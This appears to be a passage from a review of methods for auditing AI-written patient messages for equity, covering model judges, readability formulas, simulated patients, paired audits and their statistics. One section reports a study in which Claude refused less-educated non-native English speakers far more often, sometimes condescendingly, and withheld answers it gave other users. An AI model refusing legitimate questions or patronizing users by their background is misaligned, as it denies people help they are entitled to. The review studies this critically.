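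Yao and colleagues had both models score all the speeches for empathy from 1 to 3, once for cognitive empathy (showing that one understands the patient's feelings) and once for affective empathy (expressing shared feeling). Cognitive empathy averaged about 2.8 to 3.0 for every group, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment because the scale stops at 3, which left little room for a real difference to appear. Another reason for doubt is that both models averaged about 1.1 out of 3 for recognizing unstated emotions on EmotionQueen, a benchmark reported in the paper's appendix with GPT-4o as the judge. The patients in the prompts never speak, so there was perhaps little emotion to recognize, but the gap between the two results shows how much an empathy score depends on the rubric.

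Affective empathy varied more. Speeches about Alzheimer's disease averaged between 2.2 and 3.0, and those about heart disease between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on the writer and the judge. Yao and colleagues call this a bias, but the prompts described Alzheimer's as incurable and heart disease as manageable, and many good doctors would express more sorrow about Alzheimer's.

The difference by education is harder to defend, since a doctor with pancreatic cancer is presumably as frightened as anyone else. Claude's speeches to patients with medical degrees scored about half a point lower than those to the least educated group, whichever model judged them. GPT's speeches scored 0.30 lower when GPT judged them. When Claude judged them, they scored only 0.08 lower, which could easily be chance. Differences by age also depended on the judge. GPT gave higher scores to speeches for children and older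 adults than to those for people in between, while the scores Claude gave did not differ significantly by age.

The two judges agreed poorly on individual speeches. Their affective scores correlated at 0.46 for Claude's speeches and 0.28 for GPT's, and their cognitive scores at 0.41 and −0.01. The last figure is weak evidence of disagreement, because correlations are unreliable when nearly every score is a 3.

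Yao and colleagues also report that GPT inflated its own affective scores and Claude deflated its own. Most of this seems to be because GPT gives higher scores than Claude overall. GPT scored its own speeches 0.34 higher than Claude did, and Claude's speeches 0.26 higher than Claude did. Only the 0.08 difference between these gaps could reflect favoritism.

Four members of the research team then scored some of GPT's speeches to patients with the least education. GPT's scores were significantly higher than theirs for all four patient groups in this sample, while Claude's were not significantly different. The human raters also found less affective empathy in the speeches to African women than in those to European women (*p* = 0.029), but neither model's scores showed a significant gap.

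That last result would matter a great deal if it held up, because an automated audit could then pass a model that treats African women more coldly. The evidence for it is weak. It comes from ten speeches per group, and the raters had read the prompts, so they knew which women were African. The models' scores also leaned the same way (*p* = 0.138 for GPT and 0.075 for Claude), so "missed" may only mean that ten speeches were too few. Finally, the comparison was one of six in the same table. If there were no real differences and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.029 or lower would be

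1 − (1 − 0.029)⁶ ≈ 16%.

The tests aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it's too high for a firm conclusion.

The human scores are also a weak standard. Two of the four raters scored the same 20 speeches. One gave them 2.35 for affective empathy and 2.65 for cognitive empathy, and the other gave 2.75 and 2.25, so they disagreed even about which kind of empathy the speeches had more of.

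Yao and colleagues present the study as exploratory. They collected the speeches in May 2025, and both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the grades and scores are weak evidence of what a patient would get today. The difficulties with measurement are more likely to still apply.

### How reliable model judges are

A larger study from the same period, whose judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, gave better results. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, three models and a crowd of online workers answered 21 questions about the replies. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The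 median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers used to represent the three models because they performed similarly.

Agreement depended heavily on the question. Experts largely agreed about whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experience (0.76), which a rater can tell from particular phrases. They agreed much less about whether it communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). The model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other. Communicating an understanding of someone's feelings is close to a definition of cognitive empathy, so the low agreement on that question is one more reason to be careful with Yao and colleagues' stable scores.

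Kumar and colleagues gave the models worked examples, while Yao and colleagues gave only a one-line definition of each score, which may explain some of the difference. The conversations were not medical, however. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score transcripts of clinicians talking to simulated patients. Its overall scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of the human raters, while individual human raters ranged from 0.63 to 0.83 against the average of the others. The model's correlation was 0.67 for empathy and 0.43 for being explicit, which is a reason for caution about using a model to judge clarity. The researchers also chose this judge from ten model configurations using the same human ratings, which probably inflates its correlations a little.

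A model judge can match people's average score and still be poor at telling better answers from worse ones. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, a model judge gave answers an average of 3.76 for how well they suited their audience, and people gave 3.62. But the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.50, compared with 0.72 for whether the person could act on the advice. The weaker result is more relevant here because a tailored note needs to suit its audience.

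A judge can also have the opposite problem and give nearly every answer a high score. *EmplifAI* (2026) tested a judge on empathetic medical conversations that models had written in Japanese. For one of the models, the judge's average scores on seven measures ranged from 4.97 to 5 out of 5, while people's ranged from 3.87 to 4.57. A judge that scores this way can't detect a gap between the answers that different groups of patients get.

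Newer models haven't removed the problem of favoritism. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being told who wrote them. Ranking takes care of the difference in strictness that complicates Yao and colleagues' result, because every judge has the same eight places to give out. For each answer, the researchers calculated

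bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the model favored its own answer. All eight models did, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the bias, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Their criteria covered accuracy and completeness but not empathy, so the size of the bias in empathy ratings is unknown.

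Not all of these faults matter equally for equity. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer to a patient in group *g* is

score = *e* + *b* + *c*<sub>*g*</sub>,

where *e* is the score that a careful human panel would give, *b* is the judge's general leniency and *c*<sub>*g*</sub> is whatever it adds or subtracts because of the patient's group. When a hospital subtracts one group's average from another's, *b* cancels and any difference in *c* remains. A lenient judge can therefore still find gaps, provided that its scores don't all pile up at the top of the scale. When the hospital compares scores with a fixed target, *b* matters too, and only human scores on a sample of the same answers can reveal how large it is.

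To reduce *c*, the hospital can remove the patient's group from what the judge reads. Yao and colleagues instead showed the judge the full prompt. Removing the group won't always be enough, since the judge can easily recognize a speech to an eight-year-old.

### When clinicians and formulas disagree

Clinicians can judge things that formulas ignore, such as whether an explanation makes sense, but their ratings sometimes conflict. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections, twice each, to GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. (This hospital team in Jinan, China, is unrelated to the work on difference awareness in the previous section.) Two specialists rated the 180 answers without knowing which model had written each one.

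| Model | Median Flesch-Kincaid grade | Median understandability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.9 | 4 |

GPT-5.4's answers were clearly the hardest to read according to readability formulas. But in question-by-question comparisons, the specialists rated them 0.43 points more understandable than DeepSeek's. Their 0.22-point lead over Kimi's was not statistically significant.

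One possible reason is that the specialists valued structure and good explanations. Another is that the layout inflated the formula's grade levels. The researchers' program ended a sentence only at a punctuation mark such as a full stop, so a list of five six-word items without full stops would count as one 30-word sentence. The sentence-length part of the formula would then add 0.39 × 30 = 11.7 grades instead of 0.39 × 6 = 2.3. A quarter of GPT-5.4's answers scored above grade 25, which is hard to explain by vocabulary alone. The researchers checked 18 answers by hand and found the counts were within 2%, but this check would miss the problem if the person counting followed the same rule.

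The specialists may also be the ones who were wrong. They agreed well with each other about understandability (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but no patients rated the answers, and two doctors with over ten years' experience may not notice that a patient doesn't know what "asymptomatic" means.

The specialists also scored whether the answers avoided judgmental language, a part of tone that none of the formulas measures. DeepSeek and Kimi both scored better than GPT-5.4. The scale is new, and nobody from the groups most affected by stigma helped design or apply it.

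Each model answered every question twice, and its two answers often got different ratings. A single answer per question is therefore an unreliable basis for judging a model, and Yao and colleagues' comparisons rely on single answers.

### Models standing in for patients

Clinicians aren't typical readers and patients take time to recruit, so some researchers ask a model to play the patient. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients with low or high health literacy to test models that explain hospital discharge instructions. The low-literacy patient is described as misreading dosing intervals and nodding along to hide confusion.

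Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such simulations with people's answers in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. Ninety-nine American adults each read three of four real discharge summaries and answered ten multiple-choice questions about each. Eight questions were about information, such as whether the reader knew the names of all the medicines, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary seemed. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions as people with a stated education, sex, age, ethnicity and history of medical visits.

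For each question, the researchers counted how many steps on the list of options separated the model's most common answer from that of the matching group of people. An average of 0 means the two answers always matched. The models did better on the information questions than on the questions about clarity. All four models also matched college graduates better than less educated people on the information questions, though only by 0.03 to 0.19 steps. There were 32 information questions, so 0.03 is one step on one question. Less educated people's answers also varied more, which makes them harder for any model to match, so this gap may be weak evidence of bias.

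The questions about clarity gave a more worrying result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were 0.75 steps away from those of college graduates and 1.63 steps away from those of less educated people. Two random halves of the less educated group were only 0.38 steps apart, so the model's error was much larger than the ordinary variation between people. When playing a less educated person, the model rated the summaries as less clear than the less educated group did. That group's most common answer on three of the four summaries was that the text was very clear. The other models had smaller education gaps on these questions, and GPT-5.2 matched the less educated group slightly better than the graduates.

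*LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of error. A model playing a weak reader has no trouble reading, and its answers resemble descriptions of people who do, which may contain stereotypes about education. People who struggle badly with a text also seldom write about it, so the training data contain few examples of their mistakes.

The models also erred in the other direction. On three of the summaries, Sonnet almost always answered that it could identify details such as a diagnosis or a medicine, while 54% to 87% of people said the summary didn't provide them. A hospital that relied on this simulated reader might simplify sentences people already found clear and overlook the details they couldn't find.

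These results are limited because only one participant was 65 or older and none was reading about their own illness. Most of the information questions also asked people whether they knew something without checking that they did, so someone who wrongly thought they knew it would give the same answer as someone who did. Ma and colleagues conclude that simulated patients can help with early screening but can't replace people. However, their data support using only some models for screening. On the questions about whether information was available, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 matched it only 24% of the time.

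### What each instrument can support

The table sets out what a hospital could conclude from a good result on each instrument.

| Instrument | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The words and sentences are short, compared with other texts on the same topic | The text is correct, complete or understood |
| Model judge | Large numbers of answers are similar on qualities where the judge has matched human raters | Patients feel understood, or the answers meet a target that no human rater has checked |
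| Expert rating | The facts, warnings and urgency are right | A reader without medical training can follow the text |
| Patient rating | Readers like these find the text clear, kind and respectful | They have understood it correctly |
| Comprehension test | Readers like these can find and use the information tested | The tone is right, or untested points are clear |

Model judges can also use a rubric to check for missing content, a separate task from judging clarity or empathy. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines this use.

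Patient ratings are the most direct evidence about empathy, but much of the research has used other people's ratings. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis, pooled 13 studies and found that raters judged chatbots' replies more empathetic than health professionals' by 0.87 standard deviations. The studies covered only text and used proxy raters instead of the patients receiving care. Licensed clinicians did the rating in the best-known comparison, which *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes. In another study in that review, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. Both clinicians and patients rated the chatbot answers as more empathetic, but neither result shows whether the replies suited every group of patients equally.

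Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text also affect their ratings. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, in which people found identical AI-written replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. A hospital that compares ratings between patient groups therefore has to tell every group the same thing about who wrote the note. A high rating also doesn't mean that the reader understood the text. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers rated model-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better.

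A comprehension test measures understanding more directly. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a Google model, then asked multiple-choice questions. Readers of the simplified versions answered about 4% more accurately. Accuracy fell by up to about 9% when readers couldn't look back at the text, so results also depend on whether a test allows rereading. Patients can usually reread a portal note, but they may need to remember it at a pharmacy.

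The main obstacle is the number of readers. Suppose that 80% of one group and 70% of another would answer a question about a note correctly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

readers in each group. For a difference of four percentage points (80% against 76%), it would need nearly 1,700. Asking each reader several questions reduces these numbers somewhat. Even so, no hospital could test every note this way. It could test a few common ones, such as the note for a raised HbA1c, and use the results to find out which of the cheaper instruments it can trust for the rest.

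## Testing whether patient groups receive different answers

If a hospital's notes to older patients are harder to read than its notes to younger ones, the reason could be the patients' age or their test results. A paired audit can separate the two because it changes only the cue about the patient's age and keeps the test results the same.

### Running a paired audit

The hospital first collects questions that patients might ask, such as "My HbA1c came back at 8.1%. What does that mean?" It leaves out any question whose medical answer should depend on the cue. If the cue is pregnancy, for example, it leaves out questions about taking ibuprofen.

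The hospital then chooses a cue to the patient's group and writes a version of the message for each group. One patient can mention leaving school at sixteen and the other a university degree. The hospital could instead sign the message Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, rewrite it in a dialect, or add spelling mistakes. If it uses names, it needs several for each group, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class.

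Each version of the prompt has to run more than once, because models choose their words partly at random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) uses the term "noise floor" for how often an answer changes when the prompt stays the same. It cites an experiment in which rerunning identical prompts changed 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions, depending on the model. Random changes in reading level go up as often as down and mostly average out, but a count of changed answers includes random changes in either direction. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by the same two researchers, swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions. With a noisy enough model, chance alone could produce the 9.9% figure.

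The hospital then subtracts one answer's score from the other's in each pair, averages the differences and corrects for the number of comparisons.

Young and Matthews' own audit, from November 2026, follows all these steps. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain and asked for a severity rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, which the prompt either stated or only suggested through a name. They compared each answer with the one for a White man in the same case, using the same random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) where the model supported it.

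In the larger of the two studies, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. Answers differed far more between models than between patient groups. The White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings.

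This is good evidence about pain ratings but little evidence about communication, because a model could rate two patients' pain equally and still explain it more clearly or kindly to one of them. Young and Matthews collected a one-sentence rationale with each answer but did not analyze it.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital asks 100 questions, once in each version, and measures the grade level of the answers. Answers to the patient with a degree are 0.4 grades harder on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2, so the 95% interval is

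0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.01 to 0.79.

The interval just excludes zero. There is probably a gap, but it could be anything from negligible to most of a grade.

This result depends heavily on pairing. Some questions need harder answers than others, so suppose that grade levels within each group have a standard deviation of 3. If the hospital ignored the pairs and compared the two group averages, the standard error would be √(9/100 + 9/100) ≈ 0.42, and the same 200 answers would show no clear gap, with an interval from −0.43 to 1.23.

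Even with pairing, the audit is rather small. The smallest true gap it would detect 80% of the time is 2.80 × 0.2 = 0.56 grades, and it would miss a true gap of 0.4 about half the time. Detecting a gap of 0.4 with 80% probability takes

(2.80 × 2 ÷ 0.4)² = 196 pairs.

Those should be 196 different questions. Asking ten questions ten times each would produce 100 pairs, but the hospital would learn about only ten questions. Young and Matthews had this problem in their smaller study, where each comparison had 30 or 60 pairs from just six cases. Their test for case-level differences takes the average difference for each case, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how often the overall average is at least as large as the real one. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so the two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 2/64 ≈ 0.031. That is too high to be statistically significant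 after correcting for seven comparisons, however large the gap.

Corrections for multiple testing matter because an audit usually involves many tests. Comparing five cues on four measures, for example, requires 20 tests. Even with no real differences, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average.

Holm's correction puts the *p*-values in order and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it misses more real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is less strict, compares the *k*th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *k*/20, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it and all smaller ones. It is designed to keep false alarms to an expected 5% of the gaps it reports. The gap of 0.4 grades has a *p*-value just under 0.05, so as one of 20 tests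 it would pass Holm's correction only if the other 19 had all passed first.

Failing to find a gap doesn't prove there isn't one. To show that any gap is small enough to ignore, the hospital has to decide in advance how large a gap it would ignore, then check that the 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin. In the example, the interval is 0.07 to 0.73 grades, so if the hospital had chosen a margin of one grade, it could conclude that the gap is probably real but too small to worry about.

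### Why the cue matters

Auditors have often treated a name, a dialect and a stated race as interchangeable ways of telling a model who is asking. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked the models whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request and whether an employer was breaking the law. They also asked each model to guess the user's race.

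| Cue | Example | Prompts for which GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A stored note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| First name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | 9.7% |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation by a Black participant in another study | Under 2% |

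Dialect and stated race often produced a gap between Black and White users, while names and chat histories mostly produced little or none. Which race got the better outcome could also depend on the cue. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced gaps in clearly opposite directions. If the direction found with most cues is correct, an auditor who used only one cue would get the direction wrong about a third of the time for race and a quarter of the time for gender.

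A cue can also affect an answer even when the model does not identify the group. OLMo 2 never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. The prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. *MIRA* therefore treats health literacy as a signal in the wording of a question rather than a trait of the person.

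Tonneau and colleagues allowed only yes, no or numerical answers, so their results don't cover tone or completeness. Their advice to use several cues and report each one separately still applies to a hospital's audit. If the model writes harder text for patients who mention a degree but not for those who use medical terms, averaging the two results would hide the problem.

### Audits that found gaps

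*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the best-known audit of differences by users' education. It tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about school science and common misconceptions. Each model answered the questions with no information about the user, and again with each of several short user biographies that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin.

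On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In one refusal, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had answered the same questions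 correctly for other users. The topics it withheld from some users included reproductive anatomy and women's health, which a patient might well need to ask about.

These results are more useful as a warning than as an estimate. The researchers acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves this way, and that most of the biographies were written by models and may be caricatures. The questions also didn't come from patients. The conference paper appeared in March 2026, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models from 2024, and outright refusals have since become rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found a refusal rate of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *HealMed* did not vary the user's background or report on any Claude model, so it can't rule out the gap that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

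For empathy, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tried every combination of six age groups, four genders and eight cultures, with the option of leaving each one out:

(6 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (8 + 1) = 315 personas.

Four models each replied to 300 short accounts of emotional experiences that people had written for an earlier psychology survey. Another program scored the replies from 0 to 2 for emotional reaction, for interpreting what the person had said, and for exploring feelings the person hadn't mentioned. Malik and colleagues group all three under "cognitive empathy", though emotional reaction is closer to what people usually mean by affective empathy.

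The clearest gap was for personas from what the researchers call Confucian cultures. When culture was the only cue, responses to these personas scored 0.10 to 0.56 points lower on emotional reaction, the largest drop for any culture in all four models. An English-speaking culture changed the score by at most 0.13 points. Many of the gaps shrank when the persona also had an age and a gender, which suggests that testing one cue alone can exaggerate its effect on real people, who have several traits at once.

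These differences are hard to judge because the prompt told the models to tailor their replies, asking for a response "based on my description and identity". The tailoring still looks unhelpful. "Filial" and "piety" were among the words most typical of one model's replies to Confucian personas, so a reader who wanted sympathy may have got remarks about family duty. The accounts weren't medical, and nobody from these cultures rated the replies.

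Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, looked at medical decisions by three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in all 32 combinations for each of 19 clinical cases. They ran each prompt 25 times on each model, which gave 19 × 32 × 25 × 3 = 45,600 responses.

Changing at least one of these characteristics significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. Changing the patient's sex had this effect in eight cases, and changing education in only three. The correct diagnosis ranked higher for insured patients, but the changes otherwise followed no consistent pattern. The models were consistently more likely to refer patients to another hospital if they belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance. In a separate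 test, the models judged patients with more education or higher incomes to have healthier relationships.

Each case had 1,200 responses about men and 1,200 about women, so even a gap of about four percentage points in a yes-or-no decision would be statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons. The real precision is lower because the responses come from repeated runs of the same few prompts. Liu and colleagues did not measure reading level or tone, but a model biased against poorer patients might also write to them differently, so their results are a reason to check both.

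### Why another audit found no gap

In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) gave four models the details of 100 hospital encounters with patients who had HIV and asked for discharge instructions. They gave each model every encounter four times, with the patient listed as African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White. The instructions' sentiment, reading level and most frequent words did not differ significantly by race.

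One of their tests was significant at the 0.05 level, for the number of names and other specific entities in GPT-4's text (*p* = 0.047), but none of the follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups was significant. They report at least 28 tests, so we would expect one or two false positives by chance alone.

Hanna and colleagues' study design may partly explain why their results disagree with the other audits. They ran each version once and compared the groups without using the pairs, which was enough to hide a gap of 0.4 grades in the worked example. They warn that they could have missed a real difference, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the roughly three grades between GPT-4o's speeches to the most and least educated patients in *The Biased Oracle*.

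The cue was also weak, because race was one entry in a table of clinical data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, by contrast, described a person's whole background, and Malik and colleagues asked for a reply that took the person's background into account. The studies also used different measures. Software that scores how positive a text sounds might give a good score to a cheerful but condescending answer.

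Model age doesn't explain why Hanna and colleagues and Poole-Dayan and colleagues got different results, because both tested GPT-4 and a version of Llama 3. Age probably matters over a longer period. Young and Matthews describe an early audit of pain treatment that found differences by race and gender with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a later one that found none with GPT-4 and Gemini.

The simplest explanation may be that the audits compared different groups. A model could adjust its reading level to a patient's schooling but hardly at all to race or origin, as in *The Biased Oracle*, and both audits would be right. A hospital can't take a good result for race as evidence about education, or a good result for reading level as evidence about warmth.

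### Messages that patients wrote themselves

A paired audit measures the effect of changing one cue about the patient while everything else stays the same, but real patients often differ in several ways at once. Someone with less schooling may write a shorter message, leave out the dose of a medicine and ask about a different problem. An audit of natural messages is more realistic because it includes these differences, but if the answers vary, the cause could be the patient's identity or what the patient asked.

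*How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor Responds* (Columbia Mailman School of Public Health) and *How patients write portal messages* (Medical Economics, 2026) describe an audit by Mitchell Tang and colleagues of human replies to real patient messages. The researchers analyzed 3.6 million message threads that 511,020 patients sent to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between 2021 and 2023. In most of the practices, a nurse or medical assistant read each message first and decided whether to answer it or pass it on.

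After adjustment for patients' health, the clinician and the time of the message, Black patients were 1.1 percentage points less likely than White patients to get any reply. They were also 3.7 points less likely to get one from the clinician they had written to. Overall, that clinician replied in 32% of threads. An earlier study, *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), found that Black, Hispanic and Spanish-preferring patients were less likely to get a reply within one business day.

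Tang and colleagues used about 990,000 of the threads to estimate how much of the gap message content and writing style could each account for. The topic of the message accounted for 5.7% of the gap between Black and White patients in replies from the intended clinician. Writing style, which included length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation and the opening words, accounted for 48%. Applied to the full gap of 3.7 percentage points, that is about 1.8 points. Style accounted for 60.5% of the gap between patients with only a high-school education and college graduates.

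The opening words mattered most to whether clinicians replied. They answered 38.7% of messages that began with the clinician's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. They answered 49.7% of threads with 200 words or more and 21.0% of those with 25 or fewer.

The study covers one health system and can't establish cause, so it doesn't show that adding "Dear Dr. Tang" closes half the gap. Patients who know their doctor well may be more likely to use the name, and the doctor may be more likely to answer them because of that relationship. Message length also partly reflects content, since a three-word message can't describe many symptoms. A reply from a nurse instead of the doctor isn't always worse.

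The study gives the hospital a baseline for its model. If staff already respond differently to short messages with no greeting, a model that drafts replies could narrow or widen that gap. According to Medical Economics, the researchers warn that AI trained on the same messages may reproduce the bias.

One way to test this is to take real messages and change only how they are written. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation* for people writing in a second language. They took requests that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models. The quality of the answers, scored out of five, rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, rated on a four-point scale. By comparison, quality rose by about 0.21 points with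 a tenfold increase in model size, so the effect of writing less fluently is not trivial.

The requests were for help with writing, not medical advice. Fluency also covered how well the user had developed their ideas, so some of the worse answers may reflect vaguer questions. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the request seldom reappeared in the answer, but weak organization and limited vocabulary often did. Patients might welcome simpler vocabulary, as long as the reply kept the same information.

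*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases, including questions posted on Reddit. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender, and gave some of the cases a more colorful or more uncertain tone. Five models and ten physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of the original decisions, but a colorful tone lowered agreement by about 10 percentage points. For three of the five models, changing the tone hurt performance more than changing the gender.

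A colorful rewrite might change even a doctor's impression of how ill someone is, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and that of the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed because the researchers had selected cases in which their majority decision was stable, but the models' losses are harder to dismiss. A hospital could use the same check on its own audit by taking a sample of messages, showing the two versions of each message to different clinicians, and dropping the pairs for which their advice differs.

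## Setting the reading level without losing medical content

If the hospital's audit finds that its notes about raised HbA1c average a tenth-grade reading level, the cheapest remedy is to add a sentence to the model's instructions asking for sixth-grade English. If the notes are still too hard to read, software can score each draft and send it back for rewriting. A hospital with more money and time can train its own model.

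All of these methods lower a reading-level score, and an easy way to do that is to delete medical content, such as the name of the test or how soon to call the clinic.

### Asking for a grade level

Chatbots still tend to write for well-educated readers. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* tested four of them on 20 questions about postpartum depression. Their answers' average Flesch-Kincaid grade levels ranged from 12.6 for ChatGPT-5 to 14.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between.

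With older models, asking for a particular grade worked about half the time. Krenn and colleagues counted how often rewritten leaflets reached the requested grade. Those by GPT-4 reached it in 2 of 7 analyses at fifth grade, 8 of 12 at sixth and 2 of 6 at eighth. Those by GPT-3.5 reached it in 4 of 10, 3 of 6 and 2 of 3 analyses at the same grades. There are too few analyses to conclude that eighth grade is harder for GPT-4 than sixth, and the prompt wording differed in each study.

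A newer model did much better on an easier task. Garcia Valencia, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation*, asked GPT-5.1 for short explanations of 100 transplant terms, then asked it to revise them for someone who reads at or below an eighth-grade level. The average reading level fell from grade 13.4 to 6.3, the standard deviation from 4.8 to 1.1, and no revised explanation was above middle-school level. Two doctors rated 97 of the original explanations and 96 of the revised ones as highly accurate. However, a short definition has little medical content to lose. The doctors also decided each rating together, so the results don't show whether they initially disagreed.

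Long documents are harder to simplify. In *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 summarize 85 articles about misaligned eyes in children, aiming for a seventh-grade reading level or lower. The prompt asked for summaries of no more than 800 words that middle-school readers could understand and that kept every medically significant number. The average reading level fell from grade 15.8 for the articles to 7.8 for the summaries, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the summaries' scores followed a rough bell curve, about three-quarters were still above seventh grade and nearly half were above eighth.

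Two specialists judged that 81 of the 85 summaries kept all the key concepts, data and conclusions. The summaries were only about a quarter as long as the articles, so this result depends heavily on what the specialists considered key. Summaries of case reports were the hardest to read, at grade 8.35, and averaged 828 words, which is over the limit. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to a conflict between the instructions. Case reports contain many measurements from one patient, and each number kept needs an explanation in plain words, a problem that notes about blood tests share on a smaller scale.

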